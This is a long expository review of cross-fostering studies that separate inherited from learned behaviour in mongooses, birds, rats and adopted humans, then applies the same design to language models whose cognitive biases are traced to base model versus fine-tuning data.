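Some mongooses babysit or escort far more than others. Nichols and colleagues used 21 years of observations of 800 adults in 17 groups to test whether mongooses get this tendency, too, from their escorts. They used the double-pedigree method, which has one family tree for genes and another for learning. They built the genetic pedigree of 1,912 animals from DNA, and the cultural pedigree by linking 672 pups to the 279 adults that had escorted them most.

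In outline, the statistical model was

helping = current conditions + G + C + other influences + residual

G is the part of an animal's tendency to help that is passed down through the genetic pedigree, and C is the part passed down through the cultural one. The model treats an escort as a pup's only parent, so two pups with the same escort should resemble each other half as much as either resembles the escort, as half-siblings would. This halving is a convention borrowed from genetics, and there is no particular reason for habits to fade this way, but a strong tendency to copy the escort should still show up in C.

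The model can separate G from C because the two pedigrees barely overlap. Fewer than 5% of the mongooses were escorted by their own mother, and fewer than 6% by their own father. The "other influences" included the identities of the animal, its mother, its father and its escort, along with its social group and the particular litter that needed care.

The researchers ran separate models for males and females, for babysitting and escorting, and for whether an adult helped with a given litter and how much time it spent if it did. The most probable shares of the variance in whether an adult helped were as follows.

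| | Genes | Cultural pedigree | Litter needing care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males, babysitting | 7.0% | 0.1% or less | 13.1% |
| Males, escorting | 15.2% | 0.1% or less | 10.4% |
| Females, babysitting | under 1% | 0.1% or less | 23.6% |
| Females, escorting | under 1% | 0.1% or less | 21.3% |

The genetic estimates for males are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 1.1% to 13.8% for babysitting and 4.1% to 28.7% for escorting. Genetic influence on the time helpers spent helping was not significant in either sex. The largest of all the cultural estimates was 2.4%, for the time males spent babysitting, and it was not significantly different from zero.

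Heritability in males is only 7% or 15% because helping depends mostly on the circumstances of the moment. An earlier study of the same population found that lasting differences between males accounted for only about 12% of the variation in babysitting and 25% of the variation in escorting. A rough comparison of the two datasets suggests that genes could explain more than half of these lasting differences. Once the model of Nichols and colleagues had allowed for genes, an animal's identity explained less than 0.1% of the variance. Helping depends even more on circumstances in females. Nichols and colleagues suggest that females lose more by caring for pups when they are in poor condition, so natural selection may have favoured females who help only when they are in good condition.

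The cultural pedigree is smaller than the genetic one, but Nichols and colleagues consider 672 pairs enough to detect a cultural effect, which seems reasonable unless the effect is weak. Escorts do have a lasting effect on pups' growth, though apparently not on how caring the pups become as adults. Vitikainen and colleagues followed 203 pups to the age of one year and found that, allowing for weight on leaving the den, those with an escort at every observation were about 89 grams heavier than those never seen with one. An average adult weighs about 1.5 kilograms.

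### Why the two traits travel differently

The most likely explanation is that a pup has much more chance to learn foraging than helping. For two months it follows an adult that finds and opens food, which the pup eats straight away. Adults babysit pups before the escorting period begins, so a pup does not yet have an escort to imitate, and it will not have a litter to look after until it is much older. Every escort has, by definition, helped at least once. A pup whose escort helps with every litter may therefore have much the same experience as one whose escort rarely helps, and neither could learn how its escort differs from other adults.

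Nichols and colleagues measured how often and for how long adults helped, but not how they helped. They point out that pups might still learn a style of care from their escorts, or learn helpfulness from other members of the group. The two routes of inheritance are also connected, because a male's willingness to escort is partly genetic. Genes therefore influence which adults become teachers, even if pups learn their feeding habits by watching.

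Genetic and cultural effects on helpfulness have both been tested in large samples. For foraging, however, the cultural effect is well supported but the genetic effect is nearly untested. Concluding that escorts influence foraging much more than helpfulness is therefore safer than concluding that each trait is inherited in only one way.

### Exploration and parental care in birds

Schuett, Dall and colleagues, in *Environmental transmission of a personality trait*, used ordinary cross-fostering to study exploration in captive zebra finches. They tested how the genetic and foster parents explored an unfamiliar environment before breeding, then tested the young in adulthood. The foster parents' exploration predicted that of the young, but the genetic parents' exploration did not. Body size in the young was instead predicted by the size of the genetic parents and not by that of the foster parents,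 which shows that the experiment could detect inheritance from the genetic parents.

Other experiments show why the finding should not be applied to personality in general, although the University of Exeter's press release, *Personality is the result of nurture, not nature, suggests study on birds*, presented it that way. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* measured several behaviours in cross-fostered wild nestlings, including how aggressively they reacted to handling. Genes and the rearing nest both influenced every behaviour measured, with genes accounting for 15.9% to 28.5% of the variance and the nest for 10.1% to 15.9%.

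Influences from before hatching can affect even exploration. In *Growing up in a crowd*, researchers cross-fostered chicks of a colonial species between areas of high and low breeding density. Chicks explored more if they came from low-density areas, and also if they grew up in them. Those that experienced one density before hatching and the other afterwards explored an intermediate amount, with no sign of an interaction. The evidence for an effect of origin was weaker (p = 0.05, against 0.01 for rearing), and that effect might partly reflect genetic differences between parents that nest in crowded and uncrowded places.

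Zebra finches show a different pattern when the trait is parental care. In *Genetic and Social Transmission of Parental Sex Roles in Zebra Finch Families* (2022), researchers swapped whole clutches of eggs between captive pairs on the sixth day of incubation. They filmed 35 pairs caring for foster young, then filmed those young as parents in 43 new pairs. Females that spent longer at the nest during incubation tended to have genetic mothers that had done the same (p = 0.035), while their foster parents' behaviour made no detectable difference. Males' brooding after hatching tended to resemble that of their genetic fathers (p = 0.044). These results are weak, and the study tested so many combinations of behaviour and parent that a few would probably reach significance by chance. The behaviour of a bird's current mate had a much clearer effect. A male sat on the eggs more often if his partner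 did, regardless of who had raised him.

### Licking and grooming in rats

Receiving good care did not make the mongooses more caring, but it can have that effect, and the best-known evidence comes from rats. Some mother rats lick and groom their pups much more than others, and daughters tend to resemble their mothers in this. In *Nongenomic transmission across generations of maternal behavior and stress responses in the rat* (1999), Darlene Francis and colleagues exchanged pups between the two kinds of mother. According to Pick, Postma and Tschirren in *The more you get, the more you give*, the fostered females later licked their own pups as their foster mothers had licked them. A habit acquired this way can continue down the generations, because the care a mother gives her daughters shapes the care they later give their own pups. Biologists call this a cascading maternal effect.

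Later work found that experience after weaning can undo the tendency a rat gets from early care. In *Transgenerational effects of social environment on variations in maternal care and behavioral response to novelty* (2007), Frances Champagne and Michael Meaney changed the conditions in which young females lived after weaning. Daughters of mothers that licked a lot licked their own pups less if they had been isolated, and daughters of mothers that licked little licked theirs more if they had lived in a stimulating environment. Mother rats also lick male pups more than female ones, so the care a pup receives depends partly on its sex.

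A mother's influence before birth or hatching can also carry over into later generations. Pick and colleagues bred one line of Japanese quail for large eggs and another for small ones, then crossed the lines in both directions. The two kinds of hybrid daughter had a similar mixture of genes, but one kind had large-egg mothers and the other had small-egg mothers. The daughters of large-egg mothers laid larger eggs.

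Mistaking such an influence for a genetic one can badly distort the results. When Pick and colleagues left the mother's influence out of their model, their estimate of heritability rose from 0.51 to 0.83, although both figures are imprecise because the sample had only 297 daughters. In their calculations, egg size evolved 45% faster with the mother's influence than through genes alone, but it did not evolve without genetic variation. The rat experiment therefore shows that a behaviour can pass from carer to young, but not that natural selection could build on it.

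### Adoption and selective placement

Researchers cannot swap human babies, but adopted children are raised by people other than their birth parents. The main difficulty with adoption studies is selective placement, in which an agency matches children to adoptive parents who resemble their birth parents. If an agency placed the children of well-educated mothers with well-educated couples, the children would resemble their adoptive parents in education even if upbringing had no effect on it.

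Suppose that children's education correlates 0.4 with that of their birth mothers, that the education of birth mothers and adoptive mothers correlates 0.3 because of matching, and that adoptive mothers have no influence. The children's education would still correlate 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 with that of their adoptive mothers. Similarly, an influence of the adoptive home would make children look more like their birth parents. Random fostering removes this covariance between origin and rearing in animals.

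Sacerdote (2007), in *How Large Are the Effects from Changes in Family Environment?*, found an agency that placed children nearly at random. Holt International Children's Services brought Korean children to American families and matched them to approved couples first-come, first-served. Every week it sent a small batch of completed applications to Korea, where its partner organisation assigned the next available children. Which child a couple received could depend on whether their references took eight weeks or nine to arrive. Couples could not choose a child, except that families with only boys or only girls could ask for a child of the other sex. In the 1970s the agency had no information about the birth parents, so it could not have matched children on that basis.

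Sacerdote checked the records of about 2,150 children. The adoptive parents' income and education did not predict a child's height or weight on entering the system, or age on reaching the United States. This is good evidence against selective placement, although Sacerdote had information about the birth mothers of only around a hundred children.

He then surveyed the parents and compared 1,650 adoptees with 1,196 children who were not adopted, most of them in the same families. To divide up the variance, he used a standard model from behavioural genetics, in which h² is the genetic share and c² the share due to the family environment that siblings have in common:

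- correlation between adoptive siblings = c²
- correlation between biological siblings = ½h² + c²

Adoptive siblings share a home but no more genes than strangers do, so any likeness between them must come from the home. Biological siblings raised together share both a home and half of the genetic variance. Subtracting the adoptive siblings' correlation from the biological siblings' correlation and doubling the result gives the heritability, h². For instance, if the correlation were 0.14 for adoptive siblings and 0.34 for biological siblings, h² would be 2 × (0.34 − 0.14) = 0.40.

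The family environment accounted for 14% of the variation in years of education, 33% in drinking and 35% in how selective a college the children attended. The effect on education is larger than 14% may suggest, because 14% is a share of variance and the corresponding effect is its square root, about 0.37. A family environment one standard deviation better than average would raise a child's education by 0.37 of a standard deviation. Sacerdote also found that children placed in small families where both parents had a college degree got three-quarters of a year more education than those placed in large families where neither parent did, and were twice as likely to graduate from a college ranked by *US News & World Report*.

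Genes, or something else present at birth, still seem to matter a great deal. An earlier working paper by Sacerdote on the same adoptees, *What Happens When We Randomly Assign Children to Families?*, found that having a mother with a college degree raised an adoptee's chance of graduating by 7 percentage points, compared with 26 points for a biological child.

Only 34% of the families in the main mailing replied, although Sacerdote surveyed some of those who had not again and found no sign that parents of successful children had been more likely to respond. Parents also answered on their children's behalf. Where he could compare their answers with the children's own, the correlation was 0.89 for years of education but below 0.50 for drinking, so the 33% figure for drinking is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

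The same parent described all the siblings, so that parent's assumptions about the family's habits could have made the children look more alike than they were.

The agency's rules also excluded couples who had been married for less than three years or earned less than 125% of the poverty level. Within those limits, the parents' education and income varied about as widely as in the general population, but the results don't cover very poor or violent homes, where the family environment might matter more.

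Children placed at random can still influence their new parents, just as fostered mouse pups can influence their foster mothers. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes*, a review of genetically informative research, describes a study of 316 adoptive families by Elam and colleagues. Birth mothers with low behavioural motivation, a measure of drive, tended to have toddlers who showed little interest in other people (a standardised effect of 0.17). Those toddlers tended to have more hostile relationships with their adoptive parents. Hostile adoptive parents tended to have children who were disruptive with their peers (0.11 to 0.28). Some of the apparent effect of hostile parenting may therefore have begun with the child.

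### Genetic nurture

A parent's genes can affect a child who does not inherit them. Genes that make it slightly easier for a mother to stay in education may also lead her to read more to her children or earn more money, which benefits them whichever half of her genes they inherit. Geneticists call this genetic nurture, or an indirect genetic effect. Statistical cross-fostering of mice relies on the same distinction between an animal's own genes and its mother's.

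Augustine Kong and colleagues (2018), in *The nature of nurture*, found a way to measure it in families that had never been separated. The gene copies that parents do not pass on can affect the child only through the parents or other relatives. The researchers used a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical associations of many genetic variants with a trait, in this case years of education. They calculated one score for the variants a child had received (T) and another for the parental variants it had not received (N). If δ is the direct effect of the child's own variants and η the effect of the same variants in the parents, then

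education = δT + η(T + N) + residual = (δ + η)T + ηN + residual

Parents carry both the variants they pass on to a child and those they don't, so both sets can affect the child through the parents, but only the variants passed on can also affect the child directly. In 21,637 Icelanders, the effect of the variants not received was 29.9% of the effect of those received. On this model, about 30% of the apparent effect of a child's own variants came through the parents, and about 70% was direct.

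η comes out too high if people with many education-related variants tend to have children together. The variants a child did not get from its father are then correlated with those it got from its mother, so N would predict the child's education even if parents had no influence.

Adoption offers a separate test, because adoptees do not grow up with the parents who gave them their genes. In *Comparison of adopted and nonadopted individuals reveals gene–environment interplay for education in the UK Biobank* (2020), Rosa Cheesman and colleagues found that a polygenic score explained 7.4% of the variance in education among people raised by their biological parents, but only 3.7% among adoptees. This would be expected if the score normally reflects some of the effect of the home. The result also bears on Sacerdote's genetic share, because his model assumes that genes and home environment are unrelated.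 Random placement ensures this for the adoptees but not for the biological children, and he notes that behavioural geneticists take the genetic term to include any correlation between genes and home environment.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing siblings. Chance determines which copy of a gene each sibling receives, so a genetic difference between them is unrelated to the home they share. But large samples of genotyped siblings are scarce. Guan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Family-based genome-wide association study designs for increased power and robustness*, developed a method that also uses data from people without genotyped relatives. For 19 traits in the UK Biobank, it increased the effective sample size by 47% to 107% over sibling comparisons alone. This makes direct effects easier to estimate but does not show how the indirect ones arise.

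Michel Nivard and colleagues (2024) studied 37,117 Norwegian sets of mother, father and child in *More than nature and nurture, indirect genetic effects on children's academic achievement are consequences of dynastic social processes*. In some of these families, one parent was the sibling of a parent in another family, so the children were cousins. If indirect genetic effects came only from what parents do at home, they should not extend beyond the household, but Nivard and colleagues found that processes within the household could not explain them. The word "nurture" may therefore overstate the role of parenting, because some of what Kong and colleagues measured may reflect the wealth and social position of a wider family over several generations, which the parents inherited along with their genes.

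## Songbird experiments that vary both genes and tutor

Researchers can choose a songbird's genetic parents and control, down to the syllable, the song it is taught, whereas adoption records and genetic data don't let them decide what a child will learn. David Mets and Michael Brainard of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did both to find out how a bird's song depends on its genes, its tutor and the combination of the two.

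The experiments used Bengalese finches. A young male learns his song by imitating an adult, usually his father. The song consists of syllables, which are short units of sound separated by silent gaps, and its tempo is the number of syllables per second. Some families in the UCSF colony sing faster than others. In an ordinary nest, the father provides both the genes and the tutoring, so either could explain the difference.

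Because finches lay eggs, researchers can move a bird before it can hear anything. Mets and Brainard did so within 36 hours of laying. Moving the eggs early matters because *Prenatal exposure to incubation calls affects song learning in the zebra finch* cites several recent studies in which songbird embryos responded to sound, and calls heard in the egg affected later behaviour. The origin effect may still include a prenatal effect.

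Researchers can also replace the tutor with a computer, which plays every bird the same song in the same way. Mets and Brainard (2019) did this in *Learning is enhanced by tailoring instruction to individual genetic differences*. Two foster mothers raised each chick without teaching it a song, since females do not sing. At five or six weeks, once the young male could feed himself, he was housed alone in a soundproof chamber. From day 45 to day 120, he could play a recording by hopping on a perch, up to ten times in each of three daily sessions. Every bird played at least 90% of the available songs, and those that heard slightly more did not learn better.

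### Recorded and live tutors

Mets and Brainard first used computer tutoring to study tempo. In *Genetic variation interacts with experience to determine interindividual differences in learned song* (2018), they played synthetic songs at different tempos to young birds from different families. They expected the birds to adopt the tempo they heard. Instead, most birds developed a tempo close to that of their fathers, whom they had never heard. The researchers then gave a second group of birds live tutors, adult males that were not their fathers, and the pattern reversed. UCSF's *Social Interactions Override Genetics When Birds Learn New Songs* (2017) gives these shares of the variation in the young birds' tempo:

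| | Father's tempo | Tutor's tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded tutor | 55% | 21% |
| Live tutor | 16% | 53% |

The share of variation due to genes therefore depends on how rich the teaching is. Tempo was largely inherited in the first group and largely learned in the second, so someone who studied only one group would have drawn a conclusion that was right for those birds but wrong for the others.

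If the live tutors' tempos varied more than those of the recordings, the tutors' share would have gone up and the fathers' share down, even if genes mattered as much as before. But for this alone to take the fathers' share from 55% to 16%, the total variance would have had to more than triple (55/16 is about 3.4). More varied tutor tempos could therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

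The 55% is also more than a father's genes should explain. A son receives half of his father's genes, so if birds pair at random and genetic effects simply add up, the correlation between father and son cannot exceed 0.5, and the share of variance explained cannot exceed its square, 25%. The excess probably has several sources. The colony's keepers tried to keep lineages somewhat separate, so a bird's mother may have carried genes for tempo similar to his father's. Having many very slow and very fast families in the sample would also raise the figure, and something in the egg could as well.

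It is less clear which part of live teaching makes the difference. A live tutor responds to his pupil, may sing far more than 30 songs a day and, if he is also the foster father, is there from hatching. Bistere, Gomez-Guzman and colleagues (2024) isolated one of these factors, company, in *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches*. They gave young zebra finches the same recorded song and the same number of playbacks, but housed 18 with an adult female, who could not sing, and 15 alone. The median similarity to the recording was 46% for birds with company and 28% for birds without. The recorded song had 5.87 syllables per second, not counting the gaps. Birds with a female averaged 5.44, which was not significantly different from the recording, while solitary birds averaged 7.37.

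Bistere and colleagues also knew the fathers of 16 of these birds. The six solitary ones sang more like their fathers than like the recording (48% similarity against 20%), whereas the ten with company were not significantly closer to either. This resembles the UCSF result, with company alone having the effect of a live tutor, but the solitary birds may have been remembering their fathers' songs. These finches had lived with their fathers until they were about 30 days old. Older studies cited in *Social and auditory experience shapes forebrain responsiveness in zebra finches* found that young zebra finches start to memorise song at three or four weeks, and newer studies have found effects of experience even in nestlings. The experiment is good evidence that company helps a bird learn from a recording, but we can learn little about genes from it.

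Evidence from other species with live tutors mostly agrees with the second row of the table. *Inheritance of temporal song features in Java sparrows* (Lewis, Kwong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 58 pairs of sons and the males that raised them, 30 of which were foster pairs. A son's tempo closely followed that of the male that raised him (a coefficient of 0.62, where 1 would mean that differences between tutors carried over in full), and the researchers found no effect of the genetic family tree. They suggest that live tutoring may have hidden a genetic influence, as it partly did in the finches, but their captive population may also have had too little genetic variation to show one. *Genetic Composition Is Unrelated to Song Content in a Wild Passerine* (Jablonszky, Canal and colleagues, 2026) used 15 years of recordings of wild collared flycatchers and found no link between genetic makeup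 and what the birds sang.

A live tutor doesn't override every inherited trait, though. The Scientist's *Birds Possess an Innate Vocal Signature Based on Silent Gaps* reports that Yoko Yazaki-Sugiyama and her team placed baby zebra finches with Bengalese finch parents. The young birds adopted their foster parents' syllables but kept the rhythm of their own species. Two species differ much more than two families of one species do, so a tutor may be able to shift a bird's tempo only within certain limits.

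Genes don't always influence song more than recordings do. In *Statistical learning for vocal sequence acquisition in a songbird*, researchers tutored young Bengalese finches experimentally and compared four of them with their biological fathers, which had not tutored them. The pupils retained 75% of the syllables in the tutor song but shared only 22% of their fathers' syllables, some of which were also in the tutor song. The sample is very small, but the difference is large. It seems that a finch can learn its syllables from a recording while keeping close to its father's tempo, so a finding about one feature of song may not hold for another.

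### Matching the song to the bird

If a finch is predisposed to a certain tempo, a song at that tempo might also be easier for it to learn. Mets and Brainard tested this in their 2019 study by measuring how accurately birds copied their tutor's syllables. They used a score called Song Divergence, which a computer works out from 60 bouts of singing. The program cuts the song into syllables, measures how much energy each has at different pitches, and builds a statistical model of the sounds each bird makes. If T(x) is the probability of sound x in the tutor's song and S(x) its probability in the pupil's, then in simplified form

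Song Divergence = Σ T(x) log₂ [T(x)/S(x)], summed over all sounds x

The score is 0 for a perfect copy and rises when the pupil rarely makes sounds that the tutor makes often. It doesn't measure the gaps between syllables, so a pupil that copies the syllables perfectly but sings them at the wrong speed can still score 0. It also doesn't count sounds the pupil invented.

This is the same quantity that soft-label distillation minimises, apart from its units and a term that depends only on the tutor. It measures how well a pupil has copied what it was taught, so these experiments do not test for anything like subliminal learning.

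Mets and Brainard began with live tutors. Eight pairs of finches raised 45 of their own sons and 52 randomly assigned foster sons from other nests. The researchers compared the two groups' median song-copying scores within each nest, so that both groups had heard the same tutor. The sons raised by their own parents copied the song better (p < 0.005).

One of the journal's reviewers objected that three of the eight nests seemed to drive the effect. Those nests may have driven its size, but the p-value implies that the difference went the same way in all eight. If home-rearing made no difference, each nest would be equally likely to favour either group, and the chance of all eight favouring the home-reared birds would be 1 in 256, or 0.0039. If even one nest had gone the other way, the p-value from the researchers' test would have been at least 0.0078. Mets and Brainard replied that the result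 stayed significant when they used means or other tests.

The cause of the effect is less certain than its existence, because fathers may have sung more to their own sons, or sung to them differently, and every foster son had moved nests while the others had not. Some foster sons were distant cousins of their tutors, which would have made the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

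Computer tutoring removes most of these doubts, because every bird has been moved and none has a father present to favour it. The researchers played one synthetic song, at 8.5 syllables per second, to 20 birds from 13 nests, whose fathers sang at 5.5 to 12.5 syllables per second. Birds whose fathers sang at 7.5 to 9.5 copied the syllables best. Those with slower fathers did significantly worse. Those with faster fathers also did worse, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). Because 8.5 is close to the colony's median tempo, birds from families with average tempos might simply have been better at learning any song.

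To rule this out, Mets and Brainard varied the song as well as the family. They took 28 birds from a slow, a medium and a fast background, where the fathers sang at 7.18, 7.89 and 10.31 syllables per second. They assigned each bird at random to a song at 6.5, 8.5 or 10.5. The three songs had identical syllables and differed only in the length of the gaps. This gave nine groups:

| | Slow song | Medium song | Fast song |
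|---|---|---|---|
| Slow family | matched | too fast | too fast |
| Medium family | too slow | matched | too fast |
| Fast family | too slow | too slow | matched |

Birds from all three backgrounds copied the syllables best when the song matched their father's tempo. Whether the song was matched, too fast or too slow accounted for 39.8% of the variation in copying, compared with 4.1% for family alone and 0.28% for song tempo alone. So no family learned much better overall, and no tempo was much easier to learn. The result is close to a pure interaction between family and tempo, although the 39.8% covers only the effect of those three categories, not the whole interaction. AI researchers have since asked a similar question about matched and mismatched teacher and student models.

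The table also helps explain why the slow family seemed to learn worst. Mismatched birds learned better when the song was too slow for them than when it was too fast. Both of the slow family's mismatched songs were too fast, while both of the fast family's were too slow. The slow family therefore had the worse average across the three songs, even though slow birds copied the slow song better than fast birds copied the fast one. A researcher who looked only at the averages could easily have concluded that slow singers have genes for poor learning.

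The nine groups were very small, with about three birds each. If tempo made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 27 chance that all three families would do best with their own song, so the ranking alone is not strong evidence. The sizes of the differences are more convincing. After a reviewer criticised the statistics, the researchers used stricter tests and corrected for multiple comparisons, and each of the three conditions (matched, too fast and too slow) still differed from the other two at p < 0.02. Even so, the figure of 39.8% could be far from the true value, and each background seems to represent a single family, so the birds may have differed in ways unrelated to tempo. The earlier experiment with 13 nests reduces this concern because it found much the same pattern in a wider range of families.

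The reviewers also suggested that the poor copiers might have sacrificed accuracy to get the tempo right, rather than failed to learn, because in some species there is a trade-off between singing fast and producing complex syllables. If so, the birds that came closest to the tutor's tempo should have copied its syllables less well. Mets and Brainard found the opposite in the 20 birds that had heard the same song. Those closest to its tempo tended to have the most accurate syllables, and closeness in tempo accounted for about 45% of the variation in accuracy.

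UCSF's *Genetically Tailored Instruction Improves Songbird Learning* (2019) presents the findings as support for personalised education in classrooms, while acknowledging that controlled studies of it in people have been inconclusive. Three families of finches are weak evidence for a claim about classrooms. Mets and Brainard also had a good idea of each bird's predisposition before tutoring began, which a teacher would lack for each pupil.

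### The father's tempo as a stand-in for genes

The researchers estimated each bird's predisposition from its father's song. They did not identify any genes for tempo, and they took no account of the mother, who passes on genes but has no song to measure. They argue that leaving her out made their estimates less accurate, which would tend to hide an effect of matching rather than create one. This is reasonable for her genes, but it doesn't rule out that she influenced her sons through the egg.

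A further difficulty is that the father's tempo predicted the tempo of sons who had never heard him, even though he had learned his song too. If he grew up with a live tutor, the 2018 results suggest that his tempo would reflect his tutor's song more than his own genes, which should make it a poor guide to what his sons inherit. The most likely explanation is that a finch's live tutor is usually his own father. Slow songs and genes for slow singing would then pass down the same line, so a male's song would be evidence about his genes even though he learned it.

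This overlap is also why Mets and Brainard did not estimate heritability from the colony's family tree. Two cousins may sing alike only because their fathers both learned from the same grandfather. Raising birds from different families under the same conditions avoids this problem, because the cousins' fathers never teach them.

The babbling that young songbirds produce before they have a proper song provides some independent evidence that families differ in their timing from the start. *Familial bias and auditory feedback regulation of vocal babbling patterns* describes family differences in the length of babbled syllables and in how much that length varies. Family differences in timing persisted in birds that the researchers had deafened, so the birds could not have maintained them by listening to themselves or others.

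In an ordinary nest, a young finch probably inherits a leaning towards a certain tempo and also hears a song at about that tempo, which makes the song easier for him to copy. Mets and Brainard point out that the typical tempo of their colony was a poor model for its slow and fast families. This fits poorly with the idea, often held by biologists, that all the birds of a species share one inborn template, which pulls their songs back towards the typical form whenever copying errors accumulate. If each family learns best from songs like its own, differences between families could last for generations, or even grow.

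## Experiments that swap training data between base models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) applied the two-by-two design of a cross-fostering experiment to language models, a method they call cross-tuning. They wanted to find out where models get their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists have found in people.

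The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google. OLMo has a public set of instruction data (requests paired with suitable answers) called Tulu-2, and T5 has one called Flan. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each set, using low-rank adapters and a sample of Flan about as large as Tulu-2. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which determine chance features of training such as the order of the examples, for a total of 12 models.

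### Scoring a bias

Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. In a test for anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by a number one has just seen, the model plays a manager who must decide how much testing equipment to give to a new procedure. The control version simply asks for a percentage. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. For a bias expected to raise the answer, the score in simplified form is

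bias score = (answer with the anchor − answer without it) / the larger of the two

If a model answers 60% without the anchor and 75% with it, it scores 15/75 = 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model moved opposite to the expected direction.

The researchers measured 32 biases, 30 of them with 200 scenarios each. Three of the clearest cases show how differently the biases behaved (average scores over three seeds):

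| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The framing effect, a sensitivity to how a choice is worded, depends on the base model. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, depends on the training data. The halo effect, in which one good quality influences the whole judgement, depends on the combination of model and data, since Tulu-2 data produced a stronger effect than Flan data in OLMo but a weaker one in T5.

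### Grouping the models

To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then asked whether the points formed tighter groups when sorted by base model or by training data. One of their measures was the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b its average distance from those in the other group, then

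silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The score for a grouping is the average over all the models. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and about 0 if they overlap so much that membership is uninformative. The researchers repeated the analysis with 6,000 separate scenario scores for each model.

| | Grouped by base model | Grouped by data | Grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
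| 32 bias scores | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 6,000 scenario scores | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model fitted better both times. A program that sorted the models into two groups using only the similarity of their scenario scores also separated them by base model, with two exceptions.

All of these scores are low, however. On the 32 biases, the average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases. A shared base therefore brought two models only 11% closer, and shared data brought them 4% closer. With scores this low, knowing a model's base would not let anyone predict its biases with much confidence. The base could still have a substantial effect, because random differences between seeds add to every distance and pull the silhouette towards 0.

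### Seeds as a baseline

The researchers published the scores of all 12 models, so one can also divide up the variance as in a cross-fostering experiment. Summed over the 32 biases, about 20% of the variance is associated with the base model, 13% with the data and 11% with the interaction between the two. The remaining 56% is between models that differ only in their seed. With so few seeds, chance alone would give each of the first three shares about 7%. Subtracting this leaves roughly 13% for the base model, 6% for the data and 4% for the interaction.

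This supports Itzhak and colleagues' finding that the base model matters about twice as much as the data. It fits less well with their description of the variation between seeds as small. OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Someone who trained only one model for each combination of base model and data could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of either.

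Averaging over seeds helps to a limited extent. The researchers compared their averages with scores from the original versions of the two models, which had the same base and the same kind of data but were fully fine-tuned. Across biases, the averages correlated with the original models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

### A difference that appears only after fine-tuning

The base model's influence may not be visible until fine-tuning begins. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues found in an earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (2023), that instruction tuning often introduced or strengthened biases. One of their tests measured whether a model was more likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion was believable than if it concerned made-up objects. T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.50 in its original fine-tuned version.

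OLMo also started near zero, at 0.04, but cross-tuning left it at −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan. T5 ended up at 0.08 and 0.10. Neither base model had shown much of this bias, so the two apparently differed in how they responded to fine-tuning, which comparing them beforehand would not have revealed.

### What the base model stands for

The title of the 2025 study attributes the biases to pretraining, but the experiment can show only that they come from the base model. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size, initialisation and pretraining text, and any of these could be responsible. Biologists have a similar problem when the origin effect combines genetic and prenatal effects. Separating the effects of initialisation from those of pretraining text requires base models built for the purpose.

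Itzhak and colleagues kept each base model's usual fine-tuning settings whichever data they used, so the amount of fine-tuning also differed between the models. OLMo had about 5,500 steps of 128 examples each, or roughly 700,000 examples counting repeats, and T5 had about 16,000 steps of 64, or roughly a million. If the amount of fine-tuning affects biases, that effect would appear in the results as an effect of pretraining.

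The two datasets also overlapped. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 100,000 of the roughly 326,000 examples in Tulu-2 came from the Flan collection. This overlap would make training data look less important than it is, just as cross-fostering between families with similar habits would understate the effect of upbringing.

Neither dataset was chosen to carry a particular bias, so the result concerns the incidental effects of ordinary instruction data. Data designed to instil a bias might have had a much larger effect. The experiment also used only two base models, so it resembles a cross-fostering study with one A family and one B family. The researchers' significance tests suggest that these two base models differ in their biases, but not that base models generally matter more than data.

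### The check on Llama 2 and Mistral

Itzhak and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six models that other researchers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, two base models with seven billion weights each, by full fine-tuning on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. Grouping the models by base model again fitted better than grouping them by fine-tuning data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014.

This check is closer to distillation than the main experiment. *Atlas-Chat* (2024) describes ShareGPT as conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4 that users had shared, so most of the answers come from OpenAI's models. About two-thirds of Tulu-2 consists of 114,046 ShareGPT examples and roughly 100,000 examples from other sets of model-written answers. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) lists Flan as a human-authored dataset, so in the main experiment only the models trained on Tulu-2 had other models as teachers.

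But the Llama and Mistral check is a weak test of whether the data matter, because both datasets came largely from the same teachers and one contained much of the other. Also, one team had made all three Mistral models and none of the Llama models, so any peculiarity of that team's methods would look like an effect of Mistral. And six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if sorting by base model gave the best split, this would happen by chance one time in ten.

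### Traits that follow the data

Other researchers have swapped training data between base models and found that the data mattered a great deal. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two sets of largely model-written answers, WildChat and Alpaca. They asked the models 550 questions on contested subjects such as immigration and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

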